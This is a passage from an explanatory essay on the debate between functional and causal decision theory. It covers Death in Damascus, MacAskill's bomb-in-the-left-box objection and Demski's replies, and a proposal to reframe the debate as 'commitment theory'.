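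Defenders of FDT answer that CDT also goes wrong within a single choice. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, Death predicts whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. For $1, the agent can buy a truly random coin that would give it a 50% chance of escaping. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it acts as if it already had at least a 50% chance and declines the coin. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT solves the counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. Schwarz, however, says he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong.

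### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's main example against FDT involves two open boxes, one of which the agent must take. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor who is now dead put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

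FDT recommends taking the left box. If the agent's procedure recommended that box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and not put a bomb in it, and the agent would save $100. MacAskill says this recommendation violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most utility.

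Demski replied that taking the left box is the best policy according to the probabilities that define the problem. Before seeing the note, the agent can expect that policy to save $100 in almost every case and to kill it in one case in a trillion trillion. The policy is worth adopting if the agent values its life at less than $100 trillion trillion. He added that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over that whole process.

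MacAskill objected to judging choices by a prior. If you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus, he argued, you should choose hummus. Demski answered that, judged by the prior, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like. This reply works for the sandwiches but not for the bomb case, where following the policy that looked best at the start means doing something the agent now knows will kill it.

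*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the bomb to a ransomware attack. A criminal encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that the company will pay, since a failed attack leaves him worse off. A company that never pays will avoid nearly every attack but suffer badly if a criminal wrongly predicts that it will pay. The essay argues that any predictor who responds to what an agent would have done is in effect another player, and that good policies in games sometimes lose. It also says that the word "rational" probably can't settle whether FDT's critics, who judge the losing case, or its defenders, who judge the policy, are right.

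### Two questions instead of one

MacAskill thinks FDT and CDT may not be rivals. CDT and EDT are meant to define what makes an act right, but when Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's followers get more utility, they usually seem to be recommending a procedure for an agent to run. The two can differ, as in chess, where a player wins by checkmating the opponent but needs other rules to choose a move, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate everything, including acts, rules and characters. Like Parfit, he can then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates.

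*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) agrees that there are two projects and proposes calling the LessWrong-style one "commitment theory". Decision theory is about which choice is rational, while commitment theory is about what an agent would have wanted to bind itself to do. An agent that has made a general commitment to act this way refuses blackmail and even takes the box with the bomb, without having to claim that its choice changes the past. The essay's author prefers the original view but thinks this version may be easier for critics to accept.

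According to the essay, MacAskill's proposal is still incomplete. Suppose Omega bases a bet on a mathematical fact you haven't worked out, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. If the digit is even, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 if the digit were odd. Before you know the digit, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average. But if you first hear of the bet after learning that the digit is odd, then under CDT there is no benefit in being that kind of person, because the digit could never have been even. An agent that had already made the general commitment would still pay the $100.
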